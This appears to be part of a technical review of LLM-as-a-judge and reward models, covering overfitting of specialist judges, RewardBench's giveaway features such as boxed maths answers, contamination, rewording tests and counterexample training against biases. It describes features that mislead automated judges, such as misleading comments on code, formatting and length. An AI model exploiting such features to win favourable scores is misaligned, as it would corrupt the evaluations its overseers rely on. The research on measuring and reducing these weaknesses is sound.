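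They also tested whether a judge could learn to reason before scoring. They retrained the 7B JudgeLM with GPT-4's explanations placed before the scores, and then with new explanations by o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model. On JudgeLM's own test, accuracy went from 82.7% without explanations to 82.3% with GPT-4's and 78.0% with o1-preview's. On SALAD-Bench, which is unlike the training data, it fell from 85.6% to 75.2% with GPT-4's and 72.4% with o1-preview's. However, o1-preview had to explain scores that GPT-4 had already given, and learning to justify a fixed score is different from learning to reach one by reasoning.

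### The classifier experiment

Huang and colleagues base the classifier argument on comparing a text-writing Vicuna, a score-only Vicuna and the much smaller DeBERTa. They trained a separate version of each model on each of the four judges' datasets. On JudgeLM's test, DeBERTa was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% and 82.4% for the two Vicunas and 82.4% for the published JudgeLM. DeBERTa also kept up on the PandaLM and Prometheus tests. It fell far behind only on Auto-J's, at 31.7% against 47.6% for the text-writing Vicuna, possibly because many of those texts exceed the 512 tokens it could read.

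As on the Prometheus test, the three models agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4 on JudgeLM's test. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 100 when two sets of verdicts are identical. The score was between 82.7 and 84.5 for each pair of models, and about 65 between each model and GPT-4. Huang and colleagues conclude that all three models are "inherently classifiers fitting to the same set of supervision".

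Some of this agreement is unavoidable. If several models learn to predict the same labels and mostly succeed, they will mostly agree. The correlations on the Prometheus test make it possible to estimate how much agreement the labels alone would produce. Let $r_{AL}$ and $r_{BL}$ be the correlations of judges $A$ and $B$ with the labels. If the two judges' scores had nothing in common apart from following the labels, their correlation with each other would be

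$$r_{AB} = r_{AL} \times r_{BL}$$

The text-writing Vicuna's scores had a correlation of 0.826 with the labels, and the score-only Vicuna's had 0.846. If the two judges agreed only because both follow the labels, the correlation between them would be about 0.70, the product of those two figures. It was actually 0.96. GPT-4's correlation with the labels was 0.742, so its expected correlation with the text-writing Vicuna was 0.61, and the actual one was 0.63. GPT-4 therefore resembles the trained judges about as much as the shared labels would predict, while the trained judges resemble one another far more and also make the same mistakes.

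Huang and colleagues are right that the training data largely determine a judge's verdicts on familiar material, whatever the model's architecture. But this doesn't show that the judges learned something shallow, because two models that had learned the grading standard perfectly would also make the same errors. If careful readers were split between giving an answer a 3 and a 4, both models would predict about 3.5 and miss the label by the same amount.

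Only a test on material that differs from its training data can show whether a judge has learned to recognize quality or just features that often accompany it. On LLMBar, the specialists often preferred the more attractive wrong answer, which suggests they learned the features. DeBERTa, a small model that can't generate text, did nearly as well as JudgeLM on the judges' own tests, so a high score on those tests doesn't prove broad ability.

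Huang and colleagues advise anyone who uses a specialist judge to check how closely the task matches the judge's training. To work around these limits, an earlier version of their paper also proposed having the specialist judge every case and GPT-4 rejudge those where the specialist's confidence is low. They reported that this matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost.

### New answers to judge

None of these experiments compares a specialist with its own base model, so they can't show whether the judge lost an ability in training or never had it. Singh and colleagues made this comparison in a 2026 paper, keeping the template fixed and changing what the judge had to read. They mainly asked whether a judge trained on answers from current models can still judge answers from future ones.

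The researchers divided nine open models into a weak and a strong group by how often each solved problems in DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-level mathematics questions. The four weak models, all from 2024, solved between 17% and 26%. The five strong ones, from late 2024 and early 2025, solved between 42% and 50%. The models fell into the same two groups on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics.

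Singh and colleagues trained judges on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each judge's training pairs came from only weak models or only strong models, and the questions were the same in both cases. GPT-4o was the teacher. They started from three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B) and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), or both. No judge graded answers written by its own base model.

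The table gives the judges' consistent accuracy, in percent, on DeepScaleR questions they had not seen in training. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Base model | Training | Trained on weak, judging weak | Trained on weak, judging strong | Trained on strong, judging weak | Trained on strong, judging strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8 | 27.8 | n/a | n/a |
| | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
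| | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| | SFT and DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8 | 29.1 | n/a | n/a |
| | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| | SFT and DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8 | 38.0 | n/a | n/a |
| | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| | SFT and DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

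(For the untrained base models, the two figures are simply their accuracy on weak and on strong models' answers.)

Singh and colleagues define two measures. *FutureProof* is the change in a judge's accuracy when it moves from the weak models' answers, on which it trained, to the strong models' answers:

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

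*RefreshAdvantage* is what a developer would gain on the strong models' answers by training the judge on them instead:

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

The Llama judge trained with DPO on weak models' answers got 39.41% of weak pairs and 33.94% of strong pairs right, so its FutureProof score is 33.94 − 39.41 = −5.47 points. The same model trained on strong models' answers got 40.91% of strong pairs right, a RefreshAdvantage of 40.91 − 33.94 = 6.97 points.

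FutureProof was negative for every base model and training method, on both datasets. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that trained judges generalize poorly to stronger models' answers. But Llama's accuracy also fell by 3 points before any judge training. The average drop was 3.6 points for the nine judges trained on weak models' answers and 3.5 for the three untrained base models. Wrong answers from strong models are probably more convincing, and so harder for any model to judge. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained models were already close to guessing and had less room to fall, but a negative FutureProof score is still weak evidence that a judge has overfitted.

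RefreshAdvantage is more informative because it compares two judges on the same test. On DeepScaleR it was positive in all nine cases, ranging from 0.3 points for Llama with SFT to 7.6 for Ministral with SFT and DPO. In the paper's text, Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6 to the 24B model and infer that larger judges gain more from new data, but the raw accuracies don't support this. On MMLU-Pro, where they trained only the two Mistral models, RefreshAdvantage ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

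Another comparison confirms that the judges adapted to the models whose answers they were trained on. All three base models were worse at judging strong models' answers than weak models' answers. After training on strong models' answers, eight of the nine judges were better at judging those than weak models' answers, a reversal that difficulty can't explain.

The effect is still modest compared with the improvement that carried over. On average, training on weak models' answers raised consistent accuracy on strong models' answers by 19 points, and training on strong models' answers added another 4. Part of the 19 points may come from verdicts that change less often when the answers swap places, since consistent accuracy also measures that. But a judge that had only memorized its training examples would not have improved so much on answers from models it had not seen in training.

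Judges trained on strong models' answers transferred better to weak models' answers than the reverse. On the weak models' answers, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those answers. A developer who replaces an old judge with one trained on newer answers therefore loses little when judging older models.

Updating an existing judge worked less well than Singh and colleagues suggest. They took the DPO judges trained on weak models' answers and trained them further on strong models' answers. This raised raw accuracy on strong models' answers by 3.3 points for Llama, nothing for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral 24B, while training from scratch on strong models' answers had raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. Singh and colleagues concluded that updating almost removed the benefit of training from scratch, but the near-zero figures they took as evidence are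 the small gains from updating. The updated judges had only one pass through the new data, however, compared with three for the judges trained from scratch, so longer updating might do better.

### New questions

The judges were also more accurate on questions they had seen in training. Singh and colleagues generated new answers to the training questions and compared the judges' accuracy on these with their accuracy on new questions. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. Mistral 24B, trained with SFT and DPO on strong models' answers, had the largest gap, with 81.3% accuracy on the training questions and 71.1% on the new ones. On MMLU-Pro, the gaps were at most 4.5 points.

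Training is clearly the cause here, because the untrained base models' accuracy on DeepScaleR differed by less than 2 points between the two sets of questions. The judges had probably memorized some of the solutions, which would let them pick the right response without following the argument. The largest model had the largest gaps, which fits this explanation, since larger models tend to memorize more.

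This overfitting differs from the kind Huang and colleagues describe, because the judges had learned facts about particular problems as well as how to fill in a template. It also makes it easy to overestimate a judge's quality if the test repeats training questions with new answers.

These experiments don't measure bias, because both answers in each pair came from the same model, so preferring one model's style couldn't have helped a judge choose between them. They also used only one template, so they can't show how the judges would perform with another.

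### Does training on several formats solve the problem?

The early specialist judges mostly learned one format, so an obvious remedy is to train a judge on several. Huang and colleagues accept that more training data could reduce some of the limitations, but they expect that the data will always leave some tasks uncovered.

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) describes judges trained on five evaluation tasks at once, including pairwise comparison and checking whether an answer is correct. The input specifies the task and rubric along with the question and answers, so the judge has to determine from the input what kind of judgment to make. The paper contrasts these judges with recent ones trained by reinforcement learning, which typically learn a single task from a small amount of data.

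Training on a format usually helps with that format, as with Auto-J's result on the Prometheus test and JudgeLM's training with reference drop. It can also do harm. The Prometheus 2 paper reports that joint training made the scores for single answers less accurate.

Whether training a judge on a second format hurts its performance in the first may depend on how developers combine the two. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small judge that decides whether a single response meets a criterion. Its developers turned the same training items into pairs, asking which of two responses met the criterion, and trained the judge on both versions together. Its F1 score for single responses was 2.5 points higher than with training on single responses alone.

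None of this shows that the judge has learned to follow instructions in general. A judge trained on five formats may have learned only those five. To find out, researchers would have to train it on some formats, test it on others, and compare its results with its base model's. The *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation* judge was tested only on single responses, so its result doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar formats.

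### Changes in wording and score labels

A judge can also depend on smaller details of its template, such as the wording of the request or whether the scores are numbers or letters. Most of the detailed evidence concerns prompted judges. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five general models a prompt adapted from Prometheus 2. They then listed the scores from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 to 5, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals, without changing the answers being judged.

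On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers scored by people, reversing the list changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. Using letters changed 18% and 31%, respectively. Most of these differences were small, and the correlation with human scores barely changed. For Qwen3-8B, reversing the list raised it slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. A model's rank may therefore stay the same even when many individual scores change.

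Including a reference answer labeled with a score had a larger effect. A reference labeled 5 changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark but improved their agreement with people. References labeled 1 to 4 moved several judges' scores toward the reference's score. General models are therefore also sensitive to their templates, and the difference between them and a specialist that fails when its template changes is partly one of degree.

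Prompt wording can matter just as much. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of a prompt that asks whether an answer is harmful. With one judge model, the measured share of harmful answers varied by up to 24.2 percentage points across the versions. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts on 10 questions with two judges, and the answer a judge usually preferred changed in 5 of 20 cases. One of the prompts also asked for step-by-step work, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

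Some of these changes may be noise, since judges also vary on identical prompts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items with two wordings of each request, treats separating this noise from the effects of wording as a central difficulty.

A specialist judge that ignores its instructions will look stable when they are reworded. Prometheus's results on HaluEval barely changed when Huang and colleagues asked it about factual accuracy instead of general quality. In a wording test, that lack of change would count as robustness. A useful test of a specialist would therefore include changes that should not affect the verdict, such as a synonym in the instructions, and changes that should, such as asking for the safer answer instead of the more helpful one.

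## What does a high score on RewardBench show about a judge's robustness?

RewardBench is a meta-evaluation benchmark, a set of answer pairs with known correct verdicts that developers use to compare judges. A high score shows that a judge can pick the better answer in pairs like those in the benchmark, but it is weak evidence that the judge can resist misleading features. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models that both scored 89.9% on RewardBench, and misleading features overturned 33.3% of one model's correct verdicts but only 9.3% of the other's.

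### The four sections

Older test sets for reward models came from collections of human preferences, where people disagree so often that no model can match more than 60 to 70% of the labels. For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) wanted pairs where one answer is better for a clear reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. They collected 2,985 pairs in four sections, mostly from existing datasets.

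| Section | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or given a high score by GPT-4 | From a weaker model, or given a low score by GPT-4 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Does what the instruction asks | In 319 adversarial LLMBar pairs, looks good but misses the point; the other 137 pairs are ordinary or close comparisons |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request (490 pairs) or answers a harmless one (250) | Does the opposite |
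| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code (984 pairs) or a correct mathematics solution (447) | Code with a bug, or a wrong solution by a version of GPT-4 |

A pair counts as correct if the reward model scores the better answer higher. Each section score is the percentage of correct pairs, except in Reasoning, where mathematics and code count equally. The original overall score also included a fifth section of older preference data at half weight. Many later comparisons leave it out, so ArmoRM, the leading open reward model in mid-2024, has an overall score of 89.0 in one paper and 90.8 in another. The averages below cover only the four main sections.

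In Chat, the two answers in a pair often differ hugely in quality. One group of pairs compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, one of the weakest chat models of 2023. For another group, Lambert and colleagues took some account of length by choosing two models that differed a lot in quality but whose answers had almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters).

The 37 pairs in Chat Hard that come from MT-Bench are more problematic because they reward a judge for stylistic preferences it has inherited from GPT-4. GPT-4 had scored one answer in each pair 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6. Lambert and colleagues checked these pairs by hand and found that most differed in style, such as length. They kept GPT-4's choice as the correct one wherever there was some reason for it.

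### Features that give away the right answer

The mathematics pairs have the most obvious flaw. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, point out that the correct solution always gives its final result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one always gives it under the heading "# Answer". A judge could get all 447 pairs right from this difference alone. Mathematics makes up half of one of the four sections, so this would raise the judge's average score by about 6 points over guessing on those pairs.

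The correct and wrong solutions also differ in length and style. *AceMath* (2024) notes that people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and that human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. This difference may partly explain why reward models score above 95% on these pairs. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that the developers of RewardMATH, a later test, made a similar criticism after finding that the correct solutions consistently had fewer steps.

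In RewardMATH, the judge has to find the one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, among ten. According to *AceMath*, most reward models did so about 30% of the time or less. Much of the fall from 95% comes from having nine wrong solutions to reject instead of one. If the nine comparisons were independent, a judge that was right in 87% of them would pick the correct solution only 29% of the time.

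In the Safety section, too, the better answer often has an obvious feature, as it is a refusal in two thirds of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the question sounds alarming but is harmless and the refusal is the worse answer, so a judge that simply favors refusals tends to get these pairs wrong. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat chose the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests but chose the helpful answer for only 41.6% of the harmless ones. UltraRM-13B, a reward model, had the opposite problem, choosing the refusal for 18% of the dangerous requests and the helpful answer for 94.8% of the harmless ones.

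Surface features help a judge least in the code pairs, where the correct and faulty programs often differ by only one or two tokens. Length, tone and layout are nearly identical in both, so the judge has to find the bug. That makes these pairs a good test of ability, but it also means they can't reveal a bias toward any of those features.

In general, a bias only costs a judge points when the feature it likes belongs to the worse answer. Suppose a judge decides a share $q$ of the pairs by some surface feature and the rest on quality, and that it gets a share $a$ of the latter right. If the better answer has the feature in a share $c$ of the pairs, the judge's accuracy is

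$$\text{Acc} = (1-q)\,a + q\,c$$

A judge with $q = 0.3$ and $a = 0.9$ scores 90% on a benchmark where $c$ is 0.9, 78% where it is 0.5, and 66% where it is 0.1. The judge is equally biased in all three cases. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, $c$ is 1 for the boxed result, so a preference for boxes can only raise a judge's score.

### How specialist judges scored

In October 2024, Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared the results of their Skywork-Reward models with those of other leading judges. The table combines some of these results with earlier ones from Lambert and colleagues.

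| Judge | Kind | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mid-2024* | | | | | | |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Specialist | 72.4 | 85.5 | 49.1 | 78.7 | 76.5 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Specialist | 75.3 | 93.0 | 47.1 | 83.5 | 77.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | General | 77.8 | 95.0 | 64.0 | 73.4 | 78.7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 82.7 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
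| *October 2024* | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 86.7 | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted | 86.8 | 94.1 | 77.0 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| SFR-nemo-12B-Judge | Specialist | 90.3 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 95.1 |
| SFR-LLaMa-3.1-70B-Judge | Specialist | 92.7 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 91.6 | 97.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

Within a few months, the best specialist judges went from well behind GPT-4o to well ahead of it, although RewardBench's maintainers had not verified the scores of the two SFR judges. Nearly every judge scores above 90% on Chat, so that section hardly separates them. Chat Hard separates them most clearly and also focuses most on misleading features.

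Both versions of Prometheus 2 scored below chance on Chat Hard. Mixtral, the base model of the larger version, scored 17 points higher than that version on Chat Hard but 10 points lower on Safety. This comparison is rough, because Lambert and colleagues scored many chat models, probably including Mixtral, by the probability they gave to each answer instead of asking for a verdict. Still, the weak Chat Hard result was a useful warning that the 7B version was easy to mislead, which its mediocre average did not reveal. In 2026, it had the highest BSR of the 18 judges in JudgeBiasBench.

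Starling-RM-34B is an even clearer case. It agreed with the labels on 91.9% of the MT-Bench pairs in Chat Hard, where GPT-4's style preferences helped determine which answer was labeled as better. On LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, where the worse answer answers a slightly different question well, it chose the better answer only 31.3% of the time.

### Equal scores and unequal biases

Zhou and colleagues ran several judges on RewardBench and on JudgeBench, RMB and RM-Bench, which also cover tasks such as chat, reasoning and safety. A generative judge got credit only if it picked the better answer in both orders, as with consistent accuracy. Guessing would therefore score about 25%, compared with 50% for a reward model, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. All figures are percentages.

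| Judge | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative judges* | | | | | |
| Selene-1-Mini, specialist | 23.9 | 80.2 | 24.9 | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 22.2 | 59.5 | 45.4 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 26.9 | 68.3 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| *Reward models* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary preferences | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
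| Qwen2.5-7B, with bias-targeted data | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary preferences | 31.2 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 72.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with bias-targeted data | 9.3 | 89.9 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

Selene leads Qwen3-8B by more than 20 points on RewardBench but trails it by as much on JudgeBench, where Selene does no better than guessing. The two models have nearly the same BSR, so neither benchmark is a good guide to their overall sensitivity to misleading features.

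Much of Selene's lead on RewardBench probably comes from being less sensitive to the order of the answers. In JudgeBiasBench's position test, Qwen3-8B was right on 86.4% of the pairs when the better answer came first, but swapping the order overturned 45.8% of those verdicts, so it was right in both orders on $86.4 \times (1 - 0.458) = 46.8\%$ of the pairs. The same calculation gives 60.8% for Selene and 59.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, which ranks the three judges as RewardBench does. Scoring in both orders thus makes a benchmark partly a test of position bias, and can make a judge look less capable than it is if order is its main weakness.

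Answer order has no effect on reward models, so their results are easier to interpret. The two built on Qwen2.5-7B score less than a point apart on RewardBench, but the one trained on ordinary preferences has a BSR of 33.3%, while the one whose training also included worse answers with misleading features has a BSR of 12.2%. The two Llama models show the same pattern. The other three benchmarks don't show the difference either. In both pairs, the more robust model scores lower on JudgeBench and less than 3 points higher on RM-Bench.

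The same problem appears with newer test pairs. On the original, unaltered pairs in JudgeBiasBench, which come from a different collection, a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B have nearly the same clean accuracy, at 83.1% and 83.0%. Their BSRs are 23.3% and 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy on ordinary pairs can hide a serious bias. To expose it, a test has to control where the misleading features occur, as well as use new pairs.

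### Training data that overlaps with the benchmark

A score can also mislead if the judge's training data included prompts from the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with preferences, calls this *contamination* and lists several public training sets that share prompts with well-known tests. The overlap is often accidental, since developers collect both training and test data from the web.

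*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes the best-documented case of possible overlap between training data and RewardBench. In October 2024, the team's two reward models ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard. The team had trained them on about 80,000 public preference pairs, chosen from a much larger pool. The benchmark's maintainers then told the team that about 5,000 prompts in one part of the data might overlap with RewardBench. Llama 3.1 405B had generated that part, and the maintainers suspected that Llama's own training had included the prompts. This is plausible because some of RewardBench's sources, such as LLMBar, contain prompts from popular training sets.

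Liu and colleagues looked for shared runs of more than seven words in their own data and in two other widely used preference sets.

| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The first version of the Skywork data contained matches for more than a fifth of RewardBench's prompts. Cleaning removed over 90% of the matching training prompts, but 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the data.

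When Liu and colleagues retrained the models on the cleaned data, the scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model. They should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Liu and colleagues write that every section except Chat improved, which is true only of the 8B model. For the 27B model, Chat improved a little and Chat Hard fell from 91.4 to 89.9, a difference of about seven pairs. Removing all the remaining matches made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the deleted pairs reflected preferences that conflict with RewardBench's.

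Changes this small could easily be chance variation between training runs, so the experiment can't rule out a minor effect, but it makes a large one unlikely. Another comparison also suggests that the effect isn't large, since Llama 3.1 8B scored only 86.9 after training on Preference 700K, which overlaps with RewardBench the most, and 92.5 after training on the first Skywork data.

One reason for the weak effect may be that the training data share prompts with RewardBench but not verdicts. A judge that has seen a RewardBench prompt with two other answers still has to work out which of the new answers is better. Having seen the prompt can still help with mathematics questions, as Singh and colleagues' judges did better on familiar problems even when the answers were new. This is less likely with open-ended chat prompts, because they have no single solution to memorize.

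Overfitting doesn't require shared text, however. Liu and colleagues compared eight training objectives by their RewardBench scores, and five came within half a point of each other. Choosing the top scorer when results are this close favors whichever objective happens to suit these 2,985 pairs. After the release, they filtered and extended their data further and reached 96.8 with the 27B model, but held that model back for more testing. They write that it was unclear whether such high scores reflected overfitting or a real improvement. Many teams compete on the same leaderboard, so this selection continues from one paper to the next even if each team is careful.

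Some researchers now choose benchmarks by date to reduce contamination. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks published at most one month before the base model, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them. However, a new benchmark can still have features that give away the right answer.

### Rewording the benchmark

Another way to look for overfitting is to change the test without changing the right verdicts. Wu and colleagues made 28 kinds of changes to RewardBench. Some follow a fixed rule, such as adding quotation marks around every text or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, with paraphrases, typing errors and errors from speech recognition. A third group targets code, mathematics and safety. For a question $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, a robust judge should rank the altered answers as it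 did the originals:

$$\mathbb{1}\big[RM(x, y_w) > RM(x, y_l)\big] = \mathbb{1}\big[RM(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_w) > RM(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_l)\big]$$

Here $RM$ is the judge's score and the tilde marks an altered text. Both answers are usually altered in the same way, so a change that makes one look worse does the same to the other.

In December 2024, Wu and colleagues tested seven of the top reward models on RewardBench and the top three publicly available generative judges. The three judges, two sizes of Skywork-Critic and Meta's Self-taught-evaluator, were all specialists. Changing the wording of the benchmark's pairs substantially lowered accuracy in both groups, for small and large models alike, sometimes to below chance. The reward model that was best on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes, so its lead on RewardBench depended partly on how the pairs happened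 to be worded.

Some of these changes are fairer than others. One is a deliberate trick that adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one. The swap of answer formats in the mathematics pairs is more relevant here because it tests a feature of RewardBench itself. When Wu and colleagues put the wrong result in the box and the correct one under the heading, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Correct solutions scored lower than before, and wrong ones scored higher.

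The accuracy formula gives a rough estimate of how much the format mattered. The box always marked the correct solution before the swap ($c = 1$) and the wrong one afterwards ($c = 0$). If the judge decided each pair either by format or by the mathematics, the share decided by format equals the difference between the two accuracies, which is at least 22%. On the other pairs it would have been right about 94% of the time. With formats that gave no clue ($c = 0.5$), its overall accuracy would have been about 84%. The judge had learned a good deal about mathematics, but its RewardBench score overstated how much.

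It is harder to say whether the judges had overfitted to RewardBench in particular. They could have learned to trust boxed results from any mathematics data in which correct solutions use boxes. Wu and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings of open-ended conversations. Its original scores were well below those of the leaders, but they also fell by between 9 and 21 points per section when the team altered the pairs. A large drop therefore shows that a judge is brittle, but it isn't enough to show that its developers tuned it to the benchmark.

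### Do the scores predict usefulness?

A judge with some biases can still be useful for choosing the best of several answers or for training another model. When Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, they called the link between its scores and success in training a crucial open question and said their first experiments on it were under way.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces another benchmark, MRMBench, which tests how well reward models capture several separate dimensions of preference. The paper reports a strong positive correlation between performance on these dimensions and performance on downstream tasks. This supports the idea that a benchmark can predict usefulness, but it doesn't show that RewardBench's average score does.

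A rise in the RewardBench score can also accompany greater robustness. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a generative judge in the ordinary way, its score rose from 68.3% to 80.4% and its BSR fell, meaning it became harder to mislead. But when they trained a reward model from the same base on ordinary preferences, it scored 89.9% and was easier to mislead than the untrained model.

Wu and colleagues provide a more direct test of usefulness. They trained a second version of their HelpSteer2 reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For an answer $y$ with the human score $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the training loss is

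$$\big(RM(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(RM(x,y) - RM(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term trains the model to predict the human score. The second penalizes it for scoring the paraphrase differently, and $\alpha$, set to 10, controls the weight of this penalty. The table gives both models' accuracy, in percent, on the original and altered pairs.

| Section | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
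|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The standard model scored higher in every section of the original RewardBench, but the paraphrase-trained model did better on the altered pairs in every section except Safety, which its training data did not specifically cover. Training on paraphrases also helped against changes that have little to do with paraphrasing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same set of changes to compare other training methods.

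Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, and in a further test they fine-tuned a language model on the answers each had picked. The paraphrase-trained model led to better answers in every setting, winning up to 59% of the comparisons. Length does not fully explain this, since it still won 58% and 57% of the comparisons between answers of almost equal length in two settings. In a third it won only 52%, which is too close to half to mean much with at most 250 pairs. A prompted Llama 3 70B graded the comparisons, so its own biases may have affected the result. If its judgments are right, the reward model with the lower RewardBench score was more useful.

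## Does training on counterexamples remove biases?

Training a judge on counterexamples makes it much less likely to be misled by the features those examples target. Counterexamples are pairs in which the worse answer has a feature that judges wrongly favor, such as extra length or an invented citation. In one well-controlled experiment, this training lowered the BSR of a generative judge from 20.7% to 10.8% and that of a reward model from 33.3% to 14.4%. It is less clear whether the judges learned to ignore the features or to penalize them. Most tests also put the feature in the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes it does even better than one that ignores it.

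### Six ways to mislead a judge

In 2024, Park and colleagues built OffsetBias, a set of counterexamples for training judges, and EvalBiasBench, a small test of how well the training works. To find the biases, they ran six models, including GPT-4, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, on existing tests such as LLMBar and looked for patterns in the mistakes. When they suspected that a feature was misleading the models, they collected or wrote more pairs with it, and they accepted it as a bias only if the models consistently did worse on those pairs.

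Length bias and concreteness bias passed this check, as did four others:

- Empty reference bias: the user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text, and the judge prefers an answer that invents the contents to one that asks for the text.
- Content continuation bias: the judge prefers an answer that continues the user's text to one that does what the user asked.
- Nested instruction bias: the user's text contains a question, and the judge prefers an answer to that question to one that carries out the user's actual request.
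- Familiar knowledge bias: the judge prefers an answer that repeats a well-known fact or idiom to one that fits the question.

Zhou and colleagues argue that familiar knowledge bias is a judgment error rather than a bias. In their example, the user asks what "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there" means, and the worse answer is that the speaker tried to start a conversation. A judge that prefers this answer has misunderstood the sentence. The other three biases on the list also seem to be partly failures to understand the instruction, so a better score on them may reflect better comprehension as well as less bias.

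Park and colleagues ruled out three other possible biases (towards bullet points, a friendly tone and repetition of the instruction's words) because these features did not mislead most of the models. They may have dismissed bullet points too soon, since attractive formatting was the most damaging feature for several judges in JudgeBiasBench two years later.

EvalBiasBench has 80 pairs, with 12 to 17 for each bias. Park and colleagues edited the pairs until they all agreed on which answer was better and whether the worse one had the intended feature. In one pair that tests for length bias, the user asks for a quick adventure story that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". The worse answer is a long tale about Captain Jack, a treasure map and a dragon, and it contains neither word. Auto-J and GPT-4o both chose it, and Auto-J's output included praise for the story's use of the given words.

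### Writing wrong answers that look right

Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but struggled to get answers that were difficult enough. Asking for a specific kind of error worked better. GPT-4 still wrote fluently and in detail, so many of the answers were attractive without further instructions.

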